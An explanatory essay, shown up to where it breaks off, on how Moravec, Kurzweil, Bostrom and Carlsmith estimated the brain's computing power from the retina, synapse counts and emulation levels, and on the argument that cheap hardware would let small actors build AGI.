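# Brain-equivalent hardware estimates and the expectation that small actors could build AGI

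## The argument and the terms it uses

From the 1970s to the 2000s, a few roboticists and futurists estimated how much computing a human brain does. They then used the falling price of computers to calculate when an affordable machine would match the brain. The best known are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing by around 2020, and Moravec expected this before 2030.

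Some early writers on the dangers of AI extended the forecast to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the range of intellectual work a human can. They worried that if ordinary desktop computers were going to be powerful enough for AGI, a small actor could build it. A small actor here means a person, club, start-up or academic group without the budget of a state or a large company. Such a builder might understand very little of what they were making.

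Written out in full, the argument has six links:

1. The human brain performs about *C* operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step such as adding two numbers.
2. The price of computing falls at a steady rate.
3. So a computer that performs *C* operations per second will cost about $1,000 by a date that anyone can calculate.
4. With such hardware people can build AGI, or can build it with less insight into how minds work than they would otherwise need.
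5. So very many people could build it.
6. So nobody could prevent it.

The first three links are a calculation. Suppose $1,000 buys *P* operations per second today, and the amount it buys doubles every *d* years. The wait until it buys *C* is then *d* × log2(*C*/*P*) years, since log2(*C*/*P*) is the number of doublings between *P* and *C*. The fourth link is a claim about engineering. Some authors claim that intelligence will follow once the machines are fast enough, while more cautious authors claim only that a builder with more computing power can get by with less theory. The last two links concern how many people would have the means to build AGI and whether any law or agreement could hold back every one of them.

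### Speed, price and two kinds of compute

A computer works through a program as a series of instructions, each one a small step such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers. Moravec rated machines in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Chess gives a feel for the unit. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer spent about 16,000 instructions on each position. Multiply the two and you get about 3 million MIPS, which is how Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, rated Deep Blue while it was playing chess. (At anything else it managed about a thousand.)

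Chip makers today rate their AI hardware in a different unit, FLOP/s, which is the number of floating-point operations a machine does each second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.25. MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because an old processor might need several instructions for one such multiplication, while a single instruction on a modern chip can do many at once. Writers on the brain have mostly ignored the difference and used the loose term "ops". For example, in a 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a Swiss project's plan to simulate a small column of brain tissue on a machine of 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, scales it up to the whole brain, and gives the result as 2 × 10^19 ops.

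Brain-equivalent hardware means a computer estimated to be fast enough to do what a human brain does in real time. Estimates of the speed required differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, was 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Bostrom used that figure as his lower bound and 10^17, a thousand times higher, as his upper bound.

Steady doubling covers a spread that wide fairly quickly, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by about fifteen years if computing power doubles every eighteen months, or about ten years if it doubles every twelve. Bostrom therefore expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

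The second link, the falling price, is usually called Moore's law. Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, that fit into a given area. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. The argument depends instead on price-performance, the computation per second that one dollar of hardware buys. A chip with twice the transistors at twice the price is consistent with Moore's law but may leave price-performance unchanged.

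Price-performance can also improve while speed stays the same, as Moravec's history of AI laboratories shows. In the early 1980s many groups bought a Vax computer, which did 1 MIPS and cost $100,000. By the middle of the decade a Sun-3 workstation did about 1 MIPS for about $10,000, and in 1990 a cheap personal computer did it for $1,000. Price-performance had risen a hundredfold, from 10 instructions per second per dollar to 1,000. Bostrom noticed that "Moore's law" was ambiguous between such measures and proposed to keep the name for the growth of computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. At first he thought the choice had made little practical difference, because density and speed had moved together. By 2000, with IBM planning a supercomputer that got its power from massive parallelism, he warned that the measures might diverge.

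The last two terms distinguish using a system from making it. Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to operate a finished system. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system by letting it learn from data. For example, suppose a neural network has a million adjustable numbers. To give one answer, it uses each number once, in one multiplication and one addition, which takes 2 million FLOP. At thirty answers a second, its running compute is 60 million FLOP/s. Now suppose the builder trained it on ten million examples. Working out how to adjust the numbers after each example roughly triples the computation, to 6 million FLOP per example, so the training compute is 60 trillion FLOP. A computer just fast enough to run this network at thirty answers a second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to train it.

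The brain estimates in the first link are estimates of running compute. Moravec distinguished this from the compute needed for training. He observed that the speech and text programs of the 1990s had taken months or years to train, but that customers received copies that were already trained. He expected the same of robots. Manufacturers would do the training on large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that could fit in a robot, and then copy the results into large numbers of less powerful machines.

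### Who argued for which links

Moravec argued for the first four links over some thirty years, and the fourth set him against his own field. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that existing computers were sufficient and that what was missing was theory. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's own work on computer vision gave him the opposite impression. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay from his time at Stanford, Moravec (1978) estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the things people do naturally, like seeing. He compared AI to early aviation, where inventors with weak engines struggled over details of design: "With enough power anything will fly." Twenty years later,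 in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) still held that the growth of computing power set the pace for intelligent machines.

In a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computing power matters. If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, Hanson observed, a funder could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depends on the fastest computer that any AI researcher can get, it is hard to see why AGI should have to wait for a $1,000 machine.

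Moravec's paper gives an economic reason for waiting until hardware is cheap. The owners of a $20 million supercomputer would use it for physical simulations that no cheaper machine could run, rather than to imitate one human when humans were plentiful. Machines with human-like performance would make sense only once they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". Moravec used the price to mark the point at which such machines would pay, not to estimate how many people could build one, and he pictured factories training robots for sale rather than a lone inventor building one. He was not alarmed by the prospect. He described advancing computers as a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, and proposed that people build arks and take up a seafaring life.

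Kurzweil's fullest statement of the argument is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He settled on an estimate of 10^16 calculations per second for the brain. He was firmer than Moravec about the second link, which he derived from a general "law of accelerating returns" in technology. He was more careful about the fourth link, writing that computing capacity alone would not produce artificial intelligence. He expected researchers to find what else was needed by scanning the brain and working out its principles, so that a machine could pass for human in conversation by 2029. He granted that AI could get out of control, but he mostly looked forward to people merging with their machines.

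Bostrom, who did take the danger seriously, dated brain-equivalent hardware by the best experimental supercomputers rather than by desktop computers. In his postscript of 2000 he said that the relevant quantity was how much computing one could buy for something like $100 million. For the software he looked to neuroscience and made "a wild guess" of fifteen years. He came close to the sixth link, though, because he thought a collective decision to ban the research might be impossible to reach or carry out, given how strongly profit, curiosity, ideology and the wish for what such machines could do motivated people to continue. That reasoning does not depend on cheap hardware and would hold just as well if only ten laboratories in the world could afford the machines.

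The step to many builders comes chiefly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Yudkowsky (2006), a draft book chapter, describes one route to global catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms until the whole is intelligent, without deeply understanding how it works and wrongly believing that it will be friendly. His "Moore's Law for Mad Science", repeated in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, expresses the same worry as a joke: every eighteen months, the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. The chapter also contains the sixth link in the argument. Yudkowsky thought that giving up a dangerous technology tends to require everybody to agree, which he regarded as impossible.

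The two groups read each other's work. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, an email of 23 March 1998, Bostrom reported that Moravec's paper had just come out in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Yudkowsky cites both men in his chapter when he suggests that molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, could produce a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined.

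But Yudkowsky kept the cautious version of the fourth link rather than the bold one. In the cautious version, very large computers make AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that they suspected AI was mainly a software problem and would need new insight. It is hard to find anyone who argued for all six links in one place. The people who did most to establish the early links had little interest in the conclusion, and Yudkowsky, who argued hardest for it, had doubts about how far hardware alone would go.

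### Timeline, 1974 to 2008

Moravec's forecast ended with a $1,000 household computer partly because he had given up on large budgets. His first plan was for a national project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody was going to pay for one, so he hoped for a supercomputer of the kind weapons laboratories had. By the mid-1980s, Moravec writes, even that seemed unlikely, and he turned to the falling cost of computing and asked when a machine of the right power would be cheap. Over the same years he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, and in the 1990s he raised it tenfold again.

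The last work of the period is Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec writes up his first estimate of the brain, about 10^12 operations per second. He thinks an Apollo-scale effort could link a million microprocessors to reach it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. |
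| 1976–1978 | Moravec argues in his Stanford essay that the millionfold gap between computers and nervous systems could close in ten years. |
| Late 1970s | Moravec now expects a supercomputer of the required power in about 20 years, if people put in the effort that weapons laboratories do. |
| Mid-1980s | For his book *Mind Children*, Moravec recalculates from the retina and gets 10^13 operations per second. He expects that much in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. |
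| 1998 | Moravec raises the figure to 10^14 and expects it in home computers before 2030. Bostrom publishes his range of 10^14 to 10^17. |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*. In October Bostrom notes that IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, has passed Moravec's figure for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seems to have occurred. |
| 2006 | Yudkowsky dates the draft of his chapter 31 August. |
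| 2008 | In March Bostrom adds that he gives less than a 50% chance to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, by 2033. Yudkowsky's chapter appears in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Cirkovic. |

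## Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec estimated *C*, the number of operations the brain performs per second, by starting with a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do. He took the number of instructions the computer needed for that job and scaled it up to the whole brain. He therefore didn't have to estimate how much computing goes on inside a neuron, which neuroscientists still disagree about. He chose the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye, because its function was fairly well understood and robot-vision programs did something similar.

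### The 1998 calculation

The retina processes an image heavily before the brain receives it. It has about 100 million neurons, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres. Moravec explains in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), an extract from *Robot*, that each fibre signals how the light in one small patch of the image differs from the light beside it or from the light in that patch a moment earlier. These differences mark edges and motion, respectively.

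The calculation has four steps:

1. Each fibre carries one detection, so one image takes a million detections.
2. A robot-vision program spends about 100 instructions on each edge or motion detection, so one image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which comes to 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should therefore take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

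Moravec drew on decades of work in computer vision. He noted that a 1 MIPS computer could track a white line and that 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road. He judged that 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find objects in clutter, because existing programs could do it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. He wrote that the data faded at that point. His figure for the brain is 10,000 times higher, and in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he described this fourth step as "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

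Moravec also estimated the brain's memory, most of which seems to be stored in the synapses, the junctions between neurons. He assumed 100 trillion synapses with one byte each, which gives 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, about the ratio that computers had kept since the 1940s. A machine with this ratio takes about a second to run through its whole memory, which buyers seemed to like. The first Macintosh, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, was fast but could run only small programs, while a later model with the same speed and four megabytes was intolerably slow.

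The agreement Moravec saw between the two estimates is weak evidence for either. One byte per synapse was a guess, although Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, said that modelling experience supported it, in the exchange that Hanson opened in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec himself pointed out that the ratio of speed to memory varies, since audio processors have many MIPS for each megabyte and time-lapse security cameras have many megabytes for each MIPS. If the brain needed a hundred times his figure for speed, its ratio would just be closer to an audio processor's.

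### The cost of doing the retina's job

Another commentator, Paul Hughes, complained that Moravec was treating neurons as simple on/off switches. Hughes thought that microtubules, the protein tubes inside every neuron, might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Wlodzislaw Duch, a third commentator, saw no evidence that they did. Moravec's reply shows that the main strength of his method is that it starts from what the whole retina accomplishes. Any machinery inside the retina's cells was already contributing to the edge and motion detections he had counted. He wrote that his estimate would include every relevant mechanism "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

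The retina does more than detect edges and motion. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review of brain estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists some of the other functions neuroscientists have found. Retinal circuits anticipate motion, signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapt to changes in lighting and suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Carlsmith was not sure how many of these functions researchers knew about when Moravec made his estimates.

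Carlsmith looked at two neural networks to estimate how much computation a fuller copy of the retina might need. Both predict how ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, respond to natural scenes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one on salamander cells in 2019. It would need about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell if it covered 2,500 cells at once. Batty and colleagues trained the other on primate cells in 2017. It needs about 10^8 FLOP/s if it covers a single cell. Moravec had allowed each cell 100 instructions ten times a second, or 1,000 instructions per second. For a million ganglion cells, the newer models would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, the second of which is as large as Moravec's estimate for the entire brain.

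This doesn't mean that Moravec was wrong by a factor of 100,000, because the networks predict when particular cells fire, which is a stricter task than finding edges, and a program written for efficiency might do it with much less computation. The computation per cell also depends heavily on how many cells share a network, because most of it happens in the first layer, which cells can share. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s when it predicts only one cell, two thousand times Carlsmith's figure per cell. Carlsmith said that he had no clear way to choose the right number of cells, and he gave these estimates very little weight. They still show that the computation needed to do "the retina's job" can differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on how that job is defined.

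The figure of 100 instructions per detection is also partly a matter of choice. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec timed a simple vision operation on a PDP-10, the mainframe that AI laboratories commonly used. The operation took at least ten seconds on a picture of 256 × 256 points, even in tight, hand-written code. The machine executed about a million instructions a second, so each point took about 150 instructions, close to the figure he used twenty years later. But he also noted that the same operation in interpreted Lisp, which was easier to write, would have needed 10 to 100 times as many computers. Parts from dismantled PDP-10s, rewired for this one task, could have done it with far fewer. He therefore assumes skilled code on a general-purpose machine. That seems fair for estimating what kind of computer somebody would have to buy, though it leaves open how skilled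 the programmer is.

The estimate also leaves open how closely the program has to follow the brain. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 10^14 instructions per second is only 1,000 per neuron. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He was thinking of programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without representing each one. In *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay from 2000, he wrote that modelling every neuron would raise the requirement, "maybe a lot". Working with larger units than edge detectors would lower it, but would make efficient programs harder to find. McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient, a view he repeated in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). If he was right, the saving could be enormous. Moravec conceded in 2000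 that this was possible, but suspected that the most efficient programs might still be far too large for a personal computer.

### Scaling up to the brain

Moravec reached his first figure for the brain, 10^12 in 1974, by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits, rather than from the retina. In a 1976 essay, he reached a similar total from an estimate of visual processing. He supposed that the visual system handles ten images a second and passes each one through about a thousand layers of processing, which makes 10,000 operations per second on million-point images. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this factor to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. For the whole nervous system, he settled on a factor of about a million.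 At roughly 1 MIPS per PDP-10, that is again 10^12.

In the mid-1980s, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 instructions per second by scaling up the retina's 10^9 by number of neurons. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14. His reason was that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Suppose the brain has *n* times as many neurons as the retina, and its average neuron takes up *k* times as much space. Scaling by neuron count, which assumes that every neuron does the same amount of computing, multiplies the retina's 1,000 MIPS by *n*. Scaling by volume, which assumes that every cubic millimetre does the same amount, multiplies it by *n* × *k*. Switching from neuron count to volume therefore multiplies the estimate by *k*, even if nobody has learned anything new about the retina or vision programs.

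Moravec recalled that *k* was about ten, but the numbers in his 1998 paper make it about a hundred. The paper gives the brain 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, so *n* is 1,000. Scaling by neuron count would then have given 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of the figure he published. His 1980s figure of 10^13 implies an *n* of about 10,000, which would fit a brain of 10^12 neurons, the top of the textbook range quoted in Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). The 1998 estimate therefore implies 10 instructions per second for a neuron in the retina and 1,000 for an average neuron in the brain.

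Sandberg objected to this in the peer commentary. He argued that the retina and brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but replacing the volume ratio with this smaller multiplier would lower the figure.

Moravec answered that volume was "a far better extrapolator than neuron count". Natural selection could produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy, so he expected it to maximise computing per unit of volume. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

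The cerebellum, which is important for movement, gives some support to Moravec's scaling by volume. According to Carlsmith, it contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but takes up only about 10% of its volume and uses less than 10% of its energy. Scaling by neuron count would therefore assign it about 80% of the brain's computing, and scaling by volume about 10%. The lower figure fits better with reports, which some researchers dispute, of people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence was affected only mildly or not at all. But this only shows that neuron count is a poor measure, not that a cubic millimetre of retina computes as much as a cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer.

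Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical of the brain. The retina has to be flat, which lengthens the distances between its cells, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could pack in more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina was "untypical" and said he would have used another structure if he'd had a convincing computational match for it. He thought his estimate for the brain could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed unusually dense computation into it. But the estimate could also be too low, since the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent and evolution may have found better designs there. In *Ripples and Puddles* he wrote that all the brain's neurons seemed to do about as much work as those in the visual system, but in the same sentence he called most of the brain mysterious.

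The Foresight Institute blog post *Early retirement* cuts the figure for the brain to as little as a tenth because, it says, the retina is probably highly optimised, doesn't learn and doesn't consist mostly of wiring. The wiring is a fair reason to lower the estimate, since scaling by volume treats long-distance fibres as though they computed as densely as the retina. But the retina's lack of learning is a reason to raise the estimate, since the rest of the brain needs extra computation to change itself as well as run. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that allowing for learning would roughly double the total, which hardly matters next to the other uncertainties.

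### The comparison with Deep Blue

Moravec's one check that didn't rely on the retina used chess. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and the machine played at about Kasparov's level. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could use his brain for chess at 1/30 efficiency. Moravec found that plausible for Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else".

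However, nobody had measured this efficiency. Moravec got it by dividing Deep Blue's rating by his own estimate of the brain's speed, and a different estimate would have given a different, equally plausible efficiency. If the brain performed 10^13 instructions per second, Kasparov's efficiency would be about 1/3, and at 10^16 it would be about 1/3,000. The comparison rules out only estimates below 3 × 10^12, including Moravec's own from 1974, and only if a brain needs as much computation as Deep Blue to play equally well. It may not, because Deep Blue relied on the speed of its search and, as Moravec acknowledged, its designers hadn't tried to make it think like a human.

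The brain's apparent efficiency depends heavily on the task used to measure it. In the caption to *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (1998), a chart in *Robot*, Moravec put human ability at general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. If the brain is capable of 10^14 instructions per second, people do arithmetic with an efficiency below one part in 10^14. Moravec had a good explanation. Evolution had shaped the brain for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while written calculation was recent and unnatural. But chess is a recent invention too. Kasparov's efficiency at it could lie almost anywhere between that of arithmetic and that of sight, so his match against Deep Blue is weak evidence of how much computing a machine would need for conversation or scientific work.

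### The sum with other inputs

The calculation is a chain of multiplications, so it is easy to rerun with other numbers. Four changes come from Moravec's own writings. He chose ten images a second because people can't tell frames apart at a faster rate, but he knew they can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. In 2000 he wrote that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions instead of 100. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which allows a volume of up to 0.05 cubic centimetres and would make the brain 30,000 times as large as the retina rather than 100,000. The last change is to scale by the neuron counts in his 1998 paper. The final two rows of the table use Carlsmith's figure for the primate model instead of Moravec's for the retina, and treat a FLOP as one instruction.

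| Inputs | Retina, operations per second | Multiplier | Brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's, 1998 | 10^9 | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| 50 images a second | 5 × 10^9 | 100,000 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 300 instructions per detection | 3 × 10^9 | 100,000 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Retina of 0.05 cubic centimetres | 10^9 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Scaling by neuron count | 10^9 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Primate model, by neuron count | 10^14 | 1,000 | 10^17 |
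| Primate model, by volume | 10^14 | 100,000 | 10^19 |

The image rate, the instruction count and the size of the retina each change the result by a factor of five or less. The scaling rule changes it by a factor of a hundred, and the choice between finding edges and predicting the firing of cells changes it by a factor of a hundred thousand. The scaling rule depends on how the rest of the brain compares with the retina, and the choice of task depends on what counts as doing the brain's work, so better measurements of the eye wouldn't settle either one.

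Changes to the inputs can also cancel out. Merkle, a computer scientist, used the same method in 1989 but assumed 100 additions for each fibre of the optic nerve, 100 times a second. This gave 10^10 additions a second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure. He then assumed that the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gave 10^12 to 10^14 for the whole brain. He considered this in good agreement with Moravec's estimate at the time, which was 10^13. With Moravec's multiplier of the 1990s, Merkle's figure for the retina would have given 10^15.

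## Kurzweil's synapse count and later estimates

Kurzweil started from the brain's wiring rather than from the retina. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the calculation behind a figure he had used since 1999:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil assumed that most of the brain's computation happens in the connections between neurons, so he did not count the neurons' own computation separately. His total is 200 times Moravec's retina-based estimate, and he called his inputs "conservatively high".

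Kurzweil's number of neurons is about right, since the best available count is 86 billion. His number of connections is at the low end. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), the summary of Carlsmith's review for Open Philanthropy, gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second for each connection is doubtful because it is roughly the fastest a connection can work. A synapse that needs five milliseconds to reset can act at most 200 times a second, and most synapses are idle most of the time. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. At that rate, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections carry 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second, 200 to 2,000 times fewer than he counted. But Kurzweil also allowed only one calculation per signal, where Carlsmith allows up to 100.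 The two errors partly offset each other, so Kurzweil's total is more defensible than his inputs.

### Matching function and copying mechanism

By 2005 Kurzweil had changed his method. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, took three parts of the nervous system that engineers had modelled and scaled each one up to the whole brain:

- **The retina.** He took Moravec's 1,000 MIPS but scaled by weight instead of volume. He put the retina's image-processing neurons at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times as much, which gives about 10^14 calculations per second.
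- **Hearing.** Lloyd Watts, who built software models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain comes to 10^14 at most.
- **The cerebellum.** A simulation of 10,000 cerebellar neurons at the University of Texas needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons that makes 10^15.

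Kurzweil thought the agreement between these results supported the approach, but the support would be stronger if the three regions were more varied. All of them deal with sensing or movement, where engineers had made progress, and none is known for planning or language. He then adopted a "more conservative" figure of 10^16, ten times his highest result, because the study of the brain was at such an early stage. This became the best-known number in his book. The imprecision didn't trouble him, since he thought that even a thousandfold underestimate would delay his forecasts by only about eight years.

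In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil again estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, but now said the estimate was based on brain regions that researchers had already simulated.

Kurzweil expected a model of a brain region's function to need little computation, by analogy with the pancreas. Engineers were testing implants that measure blood glucose and release insulin to keep it steady. These implants do the pancreas's regulating job without simulating any of its cells.

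Computers show how large the saving can be. Applied to a chip with a billion transistors, each able to switch a billion times a second, Kurzweil's 1999 method would multiply the two numbers to get 10^18 operations per second. But the chip might execute only 10^10 instructions per second, and a replacement would only need to match that. Getting the same answers by simulating the transistors would take something like a hundred million times as much computing.

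An engineer who has a chip's wiring diagram but doesn't know what its instructions do has to simulate the transistors, which takes more computation than reproducing what the chip does. The same is true of brains. A builder who understands little about how minds work would therefore need a larger computer, which affects the argument that small actors could build AGI.

Kurzweil gave a separate, much higher figure for "uploading", by which he meant copying a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality into a machine. He thought this might require simulating individual neurons and even parts of neurons. He multiplied 10^14 connections by 200, the number of times each can act per second, and rounded the result to 10^16 synaptic transactions per second. He estimated that each transaction takes about 1,000 calculations to capture the complicated ways in which a neuron combines its inputs,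 which brings the total to 10^19 calculations per second. He had started from the same count in 1999, but at that time he allowed one calculation per transaction and called the result the capacity of the brain.

### Bostrom's range and the levels of emulation

The top of Bostrom's 1998 range comes from a similar count. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. If each bit counts as one operation, the result is 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which he wrote as 10^17.

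Bostrom attributed the thousandfold gap between this count and Moravec's estimate, the bottom of Bostrom's range, to redundancy. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so a program might replace a thousand of them with something much simpler. But the firing rate he assumed could account for most of the gap by itself. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second instead of 100, his calculation gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15. He suspected that his inputs were too high, so he did not raise his estimate to allow for modelling the exact timing of signals, which he thought might add a factor of ten.

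The Swiss project in Bostrom's 2005 postscript modelled much more biology than Moravec did, so it needed more computation per neuron. Its planners allowed about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s for each of 10,000 neurons, compared with 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron in Moravec's estimate. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, ten times the total Bostrom gave.

Three years later, Sandberg and Bostrom studied the question of detail systematically in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain and running a software copy accurate enough to behave like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions between molecules at level 11. Modelling the brain in finer detail requires less understanding of what it is doing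 but much more computing power.

Brain emulation is possible only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the small-scale details. A computer has this property, so it can be emulated bit by bit without modelling the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, predicting the large swirls means simulating the small ones too. If the brain is like the fluid, there is no level of detail below which a modeller can stop, and emulation won't work.

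The roadmap includes a poll of experts at a workshop on which level of detail a brain emulation would need. Most chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic, and two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which include the arrangement of proteins inside cells. A level 4 model tracks which neurons fire and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages in the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists the roadmap's estimates for these three levels as 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

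So experts who agreed to within two levels still differed by a factor of ten million on how much computing was needed. They were also answering a harder question than Moravec's, because the goal was to copy one individual's brain, including most of its memories and skills. An AGI doesn't have to copy a particular person. The roadmap also predicted that early emulations would need more detail than later ones, because the first experimenters wouldn't yet know what they could safely leave out.

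AI Impacts (2015) found even higher published estimates, up to 10^28 FLOP/s, but considered some of the estimates it collected implausible on their face. At the low end, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, compared narrow AI systems with the brain areas that do similar tasks. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

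### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's review is the most careful attempt to explain this spread. He consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. Open Philanthropy wanted the answer mainly to help forecast training compute.

Asking how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain is more modest than asking how many the brain "has", or what the minimum would be. Carlsmith compares it to building a bridge. If the only bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a better designer might need far fewer. If that bridge is made of steel, there may be no good answer to how many bricks it is "equivalent" to.

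**The mechanistic method** adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. Carlsmith gave it the most weight. He reasoned that whatever happens inside a cell matters to the brain's work only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He divided the total into three parts:

Total FLOP/s = standard signalling between neurons + learning + other signalling

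For standard signalling, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 firings per second give 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal on the receiving neuron, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the synapses. He allowed another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether it fires, which for 10^11 neurons also comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure assumes a model of the neuron's electrical behaviour that he expected many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessarily detailed.

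Carlsmith was less sure about learning, but several models of it fit within the same range, and many of the processes involved are slow. The remaining signals include chemicals that diffuse through the brain, electric fields and the activity of non-neuronal cells. Without denying that these matter, he thought they would add little to the computation required because they are slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant than ordinary signals between neurons.

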